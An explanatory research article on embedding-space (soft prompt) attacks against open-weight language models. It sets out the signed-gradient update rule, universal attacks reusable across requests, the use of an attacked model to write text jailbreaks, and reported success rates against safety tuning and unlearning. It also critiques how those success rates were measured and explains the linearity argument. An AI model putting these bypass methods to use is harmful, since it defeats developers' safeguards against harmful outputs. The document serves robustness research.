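# Local linearity and the vulnerability of open-weight models to embedding-space attacks

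## What does someone who holds a model's weights have access to?

An embedding-space attack is a way to make a language model give a chosen kind of output, such as an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker adjusts the vectors of numbers that the model reads in place of words, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Some researchers call this a soft prompt attack or a soft token attack. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. An attacker normally needs a copy of them because a chat window accepts only text.

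That makes the attack mainly a concern for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose developers also release training data and code, and from models such as Claude, which outsiders can use only through an API, an interface to the developer's own service. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released open-weight models, and the best of them are not far behind the proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026.

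### From text to probabilities

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), a precise description of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." When a user types this sentence, software first splits it into tokens, which are mostly words and fragments of words. The vocabulary is the finite list of all tokens. Common words often have their own token, and the list also includes single characters so that every word can be spelled out. A few special tokens mark such things as the start and end of a sequence. Each token has a numeric token ID, so the sentence becomes a sequence of whole numbers.

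The model then replaces each ID with an embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents the token. It looks up this vector in a matrix that has one column for every token in the vocabulary, with column *v* holding the embedding for the token with ID *v*. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these two open-weight models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and use vectors of 2,880 numbers, so the matrix holds about 579 million numbers. A second matrix of the same size at the output brings the total to the 1.16 billion embedding and unembedding parameters that OpenAI lists. Llama 2, from 2023, has a smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). Qwen3.5-4B has a larger one of 248,320 tokens, with vectors of 2,560 numbers, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*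 (2026).

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text. The model computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can look back to. The inner product of the query and a key measures how relevant that key's position is, and the model uses these scores to weight an average of a third set of vectors, the values. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

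After the last layer, the output table turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to one. The software picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model does arithmetic on real numbers between the lookup at the start and the choice of token at the end.

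### Most input vectors correspond to no text

A request of *n* tokens to gpt-oss can take 201,088 to the power *n* forms. This number is very large even for short requests, but it is finite, and a request cannot contain anything halfway between the token for "cat" and the token for "dog".

Averaging two tokens' embeddings in gpt-oss gives a vector halfway between them. It is another list of 2,880 numbers, which the layers will process like any other, but it matches no column of the embedding table, so no text produces it. A computer can store only finitely many vectors, but at 16 bits per number, a single position has room for about 10 to the power 13,871 bit patterns, and the vocabulary uses 201,088 of them. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) remark in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that the embeddings their attack produces "do not correspond to words".

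In a discrete attack, the attacker searches for adversarial text, which must consist of real tokens, so every change replaces one token with another. An attacker who works with embedding vectors can make changes as small as they like and use calculus to choose them.

In normal use, some models read vectors that don't match any token. DeepSeek (2026) describes a vision encoder in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that converts an image into vectors and places them among the text embeddings. Someone who uploads an image can influence those vectors only by changing its pixels, while someone who runs the model from its weights can set the vectors directly.

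In some recent models, a token's identity enters at other points besides the embedding. DeepSeek-V4 has layers that split their work among many small sub-networks, or experts, and the first three of these layers use a fixed formula to select experts based on the token ID (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has a memory that it looks up using runs of two to four tokens. An attacker who gives such a model a vector instead of a token must therefore also choose a token ID to go with it. This is inconvenient but doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker runs the code and can supply any ID.

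### Loss, gradient and Jacobian

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a target. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. For one target token, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that token. It is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. For a target of several tokens, the loss is the sum or average of the losses for each token.

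A model with a two-coordinate embedding (*x*, *y*) and two tokens, A and B, is enough to show the rest. The logit of A is *f* = 3*x*²*y* and the logit of B is *g* = 2*x* + *y*⁸, two functions that Parr and Howard (2018) work through in *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning*. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, both logits equal 3, so each token has a probability of one half and the loss for target B is about 0.693.

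The gradient of a quantity is the vector that says how fast it changes with each input coordinate. The gradient of *f* is (6*xy*, 3*x*²), which equals (6, 3) at this point. The gradient of *g* is (2, 8*y*⁷), or (2, 8). Stacking the two as rows gives the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate:

| | Change per unit of *x* | Change per unit of *y* |
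|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 6 | 3 |
| Logit of B | 2 | 8 |

Raising *x* therefore favours A, and raising *y* favours B. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the current probability of A, one half, times the difference between the two rows, or (2, −2.5). An attacker can make B more likely by lowering *x* and raising *y*.

If the attacker moves each coordinate by 0.01 in that direction, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.045, to 0.648. The true loss is also 0.648 to three decimal places, and the probability of B rises from 50% to 52.3%. This prediction is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the derivatives at the starting point stay the same along the whole step. If the attacker instead moves each coordinate by 0.5, the approximation predicts a loss of about −1.56, which is impossible because cross-entropy cannot be negative. The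 true logits are 1.125 for A and about 26.6 for B, so the probability of B is almost 100% and the attacker gets the desired token even though the approximation is badly wrong.

The same definitions apply to a real model, which has far more coordinates. The Jacobian from one input embedding of gpt-oss to the logits at one position has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns. An attacker seldom needs the whole matrix, because the gradient of the loss already combines the rows that matter for the target. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, finds that gradient in one backward pass through the layers.

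Training uses the same procedure, but the developer holds the text fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the weights. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) instead freeze the weights and use the gradient to adjust the input vectors, with a cross-entropy loss that measures how far the model's output is from a target response.

### What safety tuning and unlearning change

Pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and be useful, commonly by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Safety tuning is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach its gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, such as illicit advice, and to withstand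 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals.

Safety tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it likely to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't necessarily erase its ability to answer them. Developers who want the information itself to be absent can keep it out of the training data or try to remove it after training. OpenAI took the first approach with gpt-oss, filtering harmful text, especially on hazardous biosecurity topics, from the pretraining data.

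The second course is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, without fully retraining it. One simple method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the text it should forget. A variant, gradient difference, also keeps the loss low on text the model should retain. Schwinn and colleagues used both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts, and also studied a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable unlearning of dangerous capabilities among the methods researchers need to develop.

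A safety-tuned or unlearned model is still a file of weights that its holder can read and run. The smaller gpt-oss model is 12.8 GiB and runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the rest of its behavior, not in a separate component, and safety training on text trains those weights only on input embeddings that text can produce.

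### Text access and weight access compared

Researchers often sort access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and observe outputs. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as a limited view of input embeddings, activations or log-probabilities. Some commercial services return the logits or log-probabilities of the top few tokens, with cutoffs that differ between providers (*Diff Mining*, 2026). These values give a user more information than the text alone, but they don't include gradients.

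| | Text interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, and images or sound where the service accepts them | Any vectors, including ones that match no token |
| Next-token probabilities | None, or the top few | All of them |
| Gradients | None | Of any loss, for inputs or weights |
| Activations | Hidden | Open to reading and editing at every layer |
| Retraining | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider offers one | Unrestricted |
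| Provider's filters and monitoring | Apply | Do not apply |

The last row covers protections outside the model, such as the filters that companies commonly add to screen requests and answers when they serve a model through an API. A developer can publish similar filters alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

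NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that developers also cannot rescind access to weights they have released, because people who have downloaded a copy can pass it on by other means. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because that model's weights are public.

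Holding a model's weights gives this access only to that model. Each model has its own embedding space, so a vector optimised for one has no direct use against another, and a text-only API doesn't accept vectors as input. Adversarial text can at least be submitted to other models through their chat interfaces.

Someone who holds the weights can also remove refusals by retraining the model or editing its activations. Embedding-space attacks are of interest partly because they change only the input and leave the model exactly as its developer released it.

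A gradient shows an attacker which way to move that input, but not why moving it should work, or work quickly. One explanation, which researchers first proposed for image classifiers, is local linearity, the property that a first-order approximation at an input stays accurate for nearby inputs. If a language model has this property over a wide enough region, an attacker can rely on a single gradient to make a large change in output. But the attack on the two-token model succeeded with a step of 0.5, where the first-order approximation had already failed, so a successful attack is not by itself evidence of linearity. It may succeed because the attacker can adjust thousands of coordinates, move them any distance, and compute a new gradient after every step. Or the resulting vectors may lie so far from those of ordinary text that safety tuning never shaped the model's response to them.

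## How does an embedding-space attack work, and how often does it succeed?

Schwinn and colleagues first described the attack in a few paragraphs of a 2023 paper that was mainly about faulty tests of defences. They pointed out that most researchers assumed an attacker could only submit text, while someone who wants to spread misinformation or run fake accounts can use an open-weight model. They tested the attack on Llama 2 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The model began an affirmative response to every request, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. In 2024 the same group published a paper on the attack, *Soft Prompt Threats*, and later studies mostly use that version for comparison.

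### The objective and the update rule

The attacker doesn't need to know the answer they are after. They choose a target, a short opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is a guide", and look for input vectors that make the model likely to begin that way. The attack relies on the model's tendency to continue with related text once it has started an affirmative answer, which Andy Zou and colleagues had observed earlier in 2023.

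Let *x* be the embeddings of the request and *e* a block of extra vectors that the attacker appends to them. *F* is the model with its weights fixed, and *F*(*x* ‖ *e*) stands for the predictions it makes after reading the request followed by the extra vectors. The double bar means placing one sequence after the other. With *y* for the target and *L* for the cross-entropy loss, the attacker looks for the *e* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

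*L*(*F*(*x* ‖ *e*), *y*)

To compute it, the software places the target's tokens after the input, runs the model once and reads off the probability the model assigns to each target token, given everything before it.

Schwinn and colleagues lower the loss with a rule that they apply again and again:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − α · sign(∇*L*(*F*(*x* ‖ *e*ₜ), *y*))

The subscript *t* counts iterations. ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the coordinates of *e*, and the sign function replaces each coordinate of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The step size α is the distance each coordinate moves. The 0.01 step in the two-token example worked this way, moving both coordinates equally far although the loss was more sensitive to one of them. In Llama 2 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, 20 extra vectors give the attacker 81,920 coordinates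 to move in each iteration.

Taking the sign of the gradient makes the size of the step independent of the gradient's length. In the 2023 trial, Schwinn and colleagues also succeeded without taking the sign, but needed about ten times as many iterations. When they compared several kinds of gradient descent in 2024, the signed version was the most stable.

The attacker computes a new gradient at every iteration, so a first-order approximation only has to be good over one step of size α, not over the whole path. The update rule also doesn't limit the total distance. Attacks on image classifiers usually do, because the altered picture has to look the same to a person, but an embedding-space attack doesn't need this limit because nobody has to look at the vectors.

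The 2023 version changed the embeddings of the prompt. In 2024 the group left the request's embeddings unchanged and optimised only the appended vectors. They worried that changing the request's embeddings would cause overfitting, where the model would produce the target opening but the text after it would get worse.

### Why vectors are easier to optimise than tokens

Every text corresponds to some sequence of embeddings, so the lowest loss an attacker can reach with 20 free vectors is at least as low as the lowest they can reach with 20 tokens. A low loss is also much easier to find with free vectors.

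The standard token search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, also uses gradients. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes how GCG makes a first-order approximation around the current token embeddings to estimate which substitutions would lower the loss. The approximation may be poor because replacing a token means jumping from one column of the embedding table to another, so GCG samples a batch of candidates, runs the model on them and keeps the best. An attacker who changes the embedding vectors directly can take steps short enough for the approximation to hold, and can move all the positions at once.

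Schwinn and colleagues timed both attacks in the December 2024 version of their paper. On Llama 2, GCG took 1,332 seconds per request on average and succeeded on 7.5% of requests, while the embedding attack took 1.2 seconds and succeeded on all of them. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in speed in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. Their set of six text-based attacks needed 1,731 seconds per request on one Nvidia H100 processor, against about 5 seconds for an embedding attack. They wanted to know whether developers could test a model with the embedding attack instead of the slower text attacks. Across model families, its success rate had a linear correlation of 0.87 with that of the text attacks, although asking each model directly was better for ranking them, provided the test used at least 50 requests.

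The vectors lose most of their effect when converted back into text. Jacob Chacko and colleagues replaced each optimised vector with the nearest real token and tried the resulting text on five models, with 200 requests for each. The attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* then succeeded on 5% of requests for Llama 2 and on at most 24.5% for any model, by the stricter of their two thresholds. Adding a penalty that kept the vectors close to the average token embedding raised the success rates to between 31.5% and 60.5%. Effective vectors therefore needn't lie near effective text, but an attacker can steer them towards it.

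Rounding to the nearest token also failed for Schwinn and colleagues, but they got around this by using an embedding attack to switch off refusals in Llama 2, then asking the model to write jailbreaks in ordinary language. With 200 attempts per request, these jailbreaks succeeded for 43.6% of requests. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks, and the success rate was zero.

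### One request or many

In an individual attack, the attacker optimises a separate block of vectors for each request. In a universal attack, they look for a single block that works for all of *N* requests, by minimising the average loss:

(1/*N*) · Σ *L*(*F*(*xᵢ* ‖ *e*), *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the embeddings and the target opening of request *i*, and *e* is the same for every request. The rule for updating *e* is the same as before, except that each gradient now comes from the average.

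An individual attack is easier because its vectors need to work on only one request. Its success also reveals less about the model, since it might depend on something particular to that request. If a universal attack works on requests that were not used in the optimisation, its vectors must affect refusals more generally. A universal attack is also more convenient for an attacker, who can run the optimisation once and then reuse the vectors or share them with anyone who has the same model.

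### The 2024 experiments

The first version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, a preprint from February 2024, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on the 520 requests in AdvBench: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. Schwinn and colleagues appended 1, 5 or 20 vectors and checked the model's output every ten iterations, 20 times in all. They counted a response as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I can't assist".

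Individual attacks reached an affirmative response after 9 iterations on average. On Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, they succeeded at one or more of the 20 checks for between 97.9% and 100% of requests, whatever the number of vectors. Llama 2 was harder, and the result depended more on how many vectors the attacker could use and on which outputs counted:

| Llama 2 7B on AdvBench, success in % | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
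|---|---|---|---|
| Individual attack, first output with the target opening | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Individual attack, any of 20 checks | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Universal attack on unseen requests, last iteration | 89.7 | 89.0 | 66.9 |
| Universal attack on unseen requests, any of 20 checks | 98.5 | 100 | 99.0 |

For the universal attacks in this table, the group optimised on a quarter of the requests and tested on the other three quarters. They used the same split to compare the attack with fine-tuning, which was already known to remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 iterations on harmful conversations gave a success rate of 88.8% on the unseen requests. The universal attack matched this after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90. It also used less memory and required no examples of harmful text.

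The attack beats fine-tuning only if the attacker stops it at a good moment, because it got worse when it ran for too long. Schwinn and colleagues observed that the final vectors always did less well than earlier ones, and the table's results for the last iteration range from 66.9% to 89.7%. An attack that runs to the last iteration does about as well as fine-tuning when it uses 1 or 5 vectors, and clearly worse when it uses 20.

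The published version changed the benchmark to HarmBench and replaced the list of phrases with a language model that judges whether each response is harmful. Individual attacks now succeeded for 100% of requests on every model, including two that their developers had trained to resist attacks. The universal attack on Llama 2 learned from half of the requests and reached 91.6% on the other half after 20 iterations. The paper again gives 88.8% for fine-tuning, although the benchmark and the split differ from the preprint's.

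### What counts as a success

The attack's success rate on Llama 2 rises from 68.5% to 100% because the two figures count success differently. The lower figure is based on one output per request, the first in which the model gives the target opening. The higher figure counts a request as a success if any of 20 outputs, each produced with a different set of vectors, is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues proposed this cumulative measure mainly for unlearning, where one leak shows that the information is still there. It also makes sense for jailbreaks if the attacker can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, but it doesn't measure how often any particular set of vectors works.

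The way they generated responses may also have raised the success rate. According to the appendix, the model produced 100 tokens following the request, the extra vectors and the target. If the software supplied the target opening instead of letting the model write it, the figures combine the effects of the embedding-space attack and prefilling, which starts the model's response with an affirmative opening. Beyer and colleagues found that prefilling often has a much higher success rate than a direct request.

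Keyword lists cause larger errors. A response with no refusal phrase may still be useless, and a harmful one may include a phrase from the list. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, measured both errors by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge the same responses, counting a success only if both judged the response harmful. They ran the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* on four models and two benchmarks, which gave 3,347 usable responses. In 32.7% of these, the keyword test reported a success but both judges rated the response safe. In 14.6%, the keyword test reported a refusal but both judges rated the response harmful. The worst case was Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench, where the attack's success rate was 92.2% by keywords and 16.9% by the judges.

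Li and colleagues read the responses behind these disagreements and found several kinds of harmless response that a keyword test counts as successful attacks. A model may agree to the request and then list harmless steps for something else, repeat one fragment hundreds of times, refuse in Chinese, or write a film script when asked for working code. The test can also miss harmful responses. If a model gives harmful instructions and ends with a warning that they are illegal, the test counts the response as a refusal because words like "illegal" are on its list.

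This may explain why most attacks against Mistral failed on 12 requests that Schwinn and colleagues list in the 2024 preprint. Eleven of the 12 contain the word "illegal". The target opening repeats the wording of the request, so a fully compliant answer would tend to contain the word too. The test may therefore have been unable to count any response to these requests as a success. The 12 requests make up 2.3% of AdvBench, and most of the universal attacks on Mistral had a success rate of exactly 97.7%.

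The group knew that keywords were unreliable, so it added two other measures. One was a toxicity score from a separate classifier, which rose significantly under attack for Llama 2, LlamaGuard and Mistral but not for Vicuna. The other was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Responses under attack had lower perplexity than normal ones, and the group took this as a sign that the text was still good. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, and in the 2023 trial Schwinn and colleagues had seen some responses end up repeating the same phrase.

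*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to audit several judge models, including the HarmBench classifier, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The audit covered text attacks, not embedding attacks, but two of its findings apply to any attack. Judges do worse on the distorted text that attacks tend to produce than on the ordinary responses researchers used to validate them. And when an attacker makes many attempts and counts any success, each additional attempt makes it more likely that a false positive will be counted as a success. The 100% success rate in the published version of *Soft Prompt Threats* depends on one automated judge and 20 attempts per request.

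None of these measures tests whether a harmful answer is correct. Schwinn and colleagues note that they didn't check whether forcing an affirmative opening causes models to make things up more often. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

### Success rates in 2026

More recent studies give lower figures for the same attack. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, compared it with several other methods in October 2026, on six models and the 100 requests of a benchmark called JailbreakBench. Each model had 20 runs per request, and one harmful response in the 20 counted as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the responses, and the researchers read every one that it marked as unsafe. The table also includes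 an improved version of GCG:

| Success in % | No attack | Token search | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 44 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 77 | 88 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 95 | 70 |
| Mean | 48 | 75 | 81 |

The means combine models that behaved very differently without an attack. SmolLM3 and Mistral already answered nearly every request, so the attack had few refusals to remove. On Mistral, it even reduced the number of harmful answers. Appended vectors can spoil an answer that the model would have given anyway, and Dubey and colleagues counted nonsense and off-topic text as harmless. For the four models that did refuse a fair share of requests, the average share answered rose from 23% without an attack to 79% with one. Llama 3.1 8B, which refused most reliably, went from 8% to 58%,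 a large increase that still left 42 of the 100 requests unanswered after 20 runs each.

These 20 runs also favour the attacker less than the 20 checks in 2024 did. Dubey and colleagues report that all 20 runs of a finished attack usually led to the same kind of response, whereas each check in 2024 used vectors from a different stage of the optimisation. Two methods that alter the model's internals instead of its input had higher mean success rates than the embedding attack, at 91% and 94%. The paper's own method, which adds random noise to the embeddings, did better still.

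The April 2026 study by Li and colleagues found lower success rates for the original attack. Counting only responses that both of their judges marked as successes, the attack succeeded on 18% to 49% of AdvBench requests, depending on the model, and 17% to 39% of HarmBench requests. Stricter judging can't fully explain the difference, because even by the keyword test, their run of the attack on Llama 2 and AdvBench succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 53.8% to 100% in the original preprint. They scored one final response per request and sampled it with some randomness, which would lower the figure. They were also comparing the attack with their own, and researchers often put less effort into getting good results from a competing method.

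The paper's own method returns to the 2023 idea of optimising the embeddings of the prompt itself. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance from the original embeddings. If the first attempt fails the keyword test, the attack restarts from the original prompt with a longer target, up to three more times. According to the two judges, it succeeded on 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests and 38% to 50% of HarmBench requests, and it outperformed the appended vectors on every model and both benchmarks. Some of this advantage must come from the repeated attempts. On Llama 2 and AdvBench, the success rate by the keyword test rose from 22% after the first attempt to 60% after the fourth. The attack failed on all four models for 36% of HarmBench requests and 5% of AdvBench requests.

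Li and colleagues also found that every optimised vector was still closer to its original token than to any other, so converting the vectors back gave exactly the original prompt. The earlier worry about overfitting mostly didn't come true, and the responses usually stayed on topic. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper about a defence, similarly reports that successful attacks left both the length and the direction of the embeddings almost unchanged. So although an attack can move its vectors far from those of ordinary text, it doesn't have to. The same paper reports that attacks with control over every coordinate "essentially always succeed" against all the defences tested, so its experiments limited the attacker to a fraction of the coordinates to show any difference between the defences.

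How much of this success does a single gradient provide? Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, were looking for ways to make attacks cheaper, and as a baseline they ran signed-gradient attacks with a limit on the size of the change. They used HarmBench requests and varied the number of steps, with a new gradient for each step:

| Success in % | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
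|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | 16.5 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 | 31.0 | 59.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6 | 39.3 | 41.4 | 49.3 |

A one-step attack succeeds roughly a third as often as a ten-step attack. If the models were linear over the whole permitted range, the first gradient would give the right direction, and later gradients would add little. The first gradient is informative, but most of the successful attacks needed later gradients to correct the direction.

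### Larger models and reasoning models

The largest model tested was Llama 3 70B. Schwinn and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on it in December 2024, again with 20 checks and one judge. Beyer and colleagues tested 33 open models, but nearly all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 2026 comparisons used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Within that range, size poorly predicts how well a model resists the attack. Among the four models with refusals to remove, the attack worked best on the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and second best on the largest, GLM-4 9B. The results on these smaller models are weak evidence about models like gpt-oss-120b, which are more than ten times larger and had different safety tuning.

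Reasoning models pose a further difficulty for the attacker. An affirmative opening works because the model continues as it began, and a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers has more opportunity to change course. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tests a different kind of embedding attack on four reasoning models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker optimises a single vector to keep the model reasoning without reaching an answer, which wastes the operator's computing time. An attempt counts as a success if the output reaches the limit of 4,000 tokens. The results show that one vector can disrupt a long chain of thought, but not that it can steer one towards a harmful answer.

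## Why would linearity make a neural network easy to attack?

The vectors that Li and colleagues optimised stayed closer to their original tokens than to any others, yet they often turned a refusal into an answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category, could get a picture wrong after changes too small for people to see. Inputs altered in this way became known as adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. An early guess had been the opposite, that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones.

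### Many small changes that add up

The argument starts with a model that is exactly linear. It multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An attacker may change each of the *n* coordinates by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each coordinate because digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A well-designed classifier shouldn't change its output because of differences smaller than that.

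If the attacker changes coordinate *i* by η*ᵢ*, the score changes by *wᵢ*η*ᵢ*. The best choice is to raise the coordinate by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative, so that every coordinate adds ε|*wᵢ*|. The largest possible shift is therefore

ε · (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

or ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight.

One Llama 2 7B embedding has *n* = 4,096 coordinates. If every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5 and ε is 0.002, each coordinate can shift the score by only 0.001, but together they can shift it by about 4.1. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 0.001 times the square root of 4,096, or 0.064. That is 64 times smaller, even though both perturbations change every coordinate by the same amount and so have the same length.

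Suppose the score is the difference between the logits of two tokens that start out equally likely. The aligned change raises the probability of the token the attacker wants from 50% to 98.4%. A typical random change moves it to 51.6% or 48.4%.

The advantage over random signs is √*n* in this example, so it grows with the number of coordinates. If the weights stay the same size, the aligned shift itself grows in proportion to *n*, and an attacker with 20 such vectors could shift the score by 82. But networks are usually initialised with smaller weights in layers with more inputs, in proportion to 1/√*n*. The aligned shift then grows only as √*n*, and the random shift doesn't grow.

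### From a linear score to a network

A network as a whole isn't linear, but its designers build it largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. A common nonlinear part is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output follows a single linear formula. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that such networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, with the gradient taking the place of the weights. The resulting attack is the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and takes one step:

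η = ε · sign(∇*J*)

Here *J* is the classifier's loss on the correct label, which the attacker wants to raise. Schwinn and colleagues update embeddings using the same step with a minus sign, repeated many times.

A Taylor expansion shows what the attacker is relying on. For a function *f* and a perturbation δ,

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) + ∇*f*(*x*) · δ + *R*(δ)

The first two terms are the first-order approximation. *R*(δ) is the remainder, the amount by which the approximation is wrong. For a linear function it is zero at any distance. For other functions, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use the bound

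|*R*(δ)| ≤ ‖δ‖ · (the largest change in the gradient within distance ‖δ‖ of *x*)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Local linearity therefore doesn't require a function without bends. It is enough that the gradient changes little over the distance the attacker needs to cover.

In the two-token model from earlier, a step of 0.01 in each coordinate gives a first-order change in the loss of −0.045 and a remainder of about −0.0005. With a step of 0.5, the first-order change is −2.25 and the remainder is +1.56. Making the step 50 times longer makes the remainder about 3,000 times larger in magnitude.

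Most of that remainder comes from the cross-entropy, which flattens out as it approaches zero. If the two logits were exactly linear, with the same values and gradients at the starting point, a step of 0.5 would bring the logit of A to 1.5 and the logit of B to 6, giving a loss of 0.011. The first-order prediction would still be −1.56, and the remainder would still be about 1.57, all of it due to the cross-entropy. A test that measures the loss can therefore show strong nonlinearity in a model whose logits are perfectly linear.

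### Linearity is not enough

A linear function can be hard to attack if its weights are small. If every weight in the example with 4,096 coordinates were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the score would still be exactly linear, and an attacker could still predict the effect of any perturbation perfectly. But the best perturbation with ε = 0.002 would shift the score by 0.041 instead of 4.1. To shift it by 4, an attacker would have to change every coordinate by about 0.2, a hundred times as much as before.

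For a linear score, the smallest ε that brings the score to zero, where the decision changes, is

ε = |*f*(*x*)| / (the sum of the sizes of the gradient's coordinates)

A model is easy to attack if its gradient is large compared with the margin by which it makes the right decision. The number of dimensions matters because many small coordinates can add up to a large sum. Linearity instead affects how far from the starting point the attacker can trust the gradient computed there. Without linearity, a small perturbation may still succeed, but the attacker may need to compute many gradients to find it.

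Researchers sometimes conflate these properties. A network with small gradients would lose little accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, however linear it was. Yet *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) measures linearity by the drop in accuracy under this method, taking a larger drop to mean a more linear network.

Goodfellow and colleagues' own comparison with a radial basis function (RBF) network has a similar weakness. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre and is far from linear. Under attack, theirs misclassified 55.4% of handwritten digits, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They took this as evidence that nonlinearity protects a model. But an RBF network's response also fades far from the centre, so the comparison changes the size of the gradient as well as the linearity.

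### What the linear account predicts

If local linearity explains why an attack succeeds, measurements on the attacked model should show four things.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The starting gradient stays accurate up to the perturbation that succeeds | Predicted and actual changes in the logits diverge well before the attack succeeds |
| One step does nearly as well as many, under the same size limit | Success rises steeply as the attacker computes more gradients |
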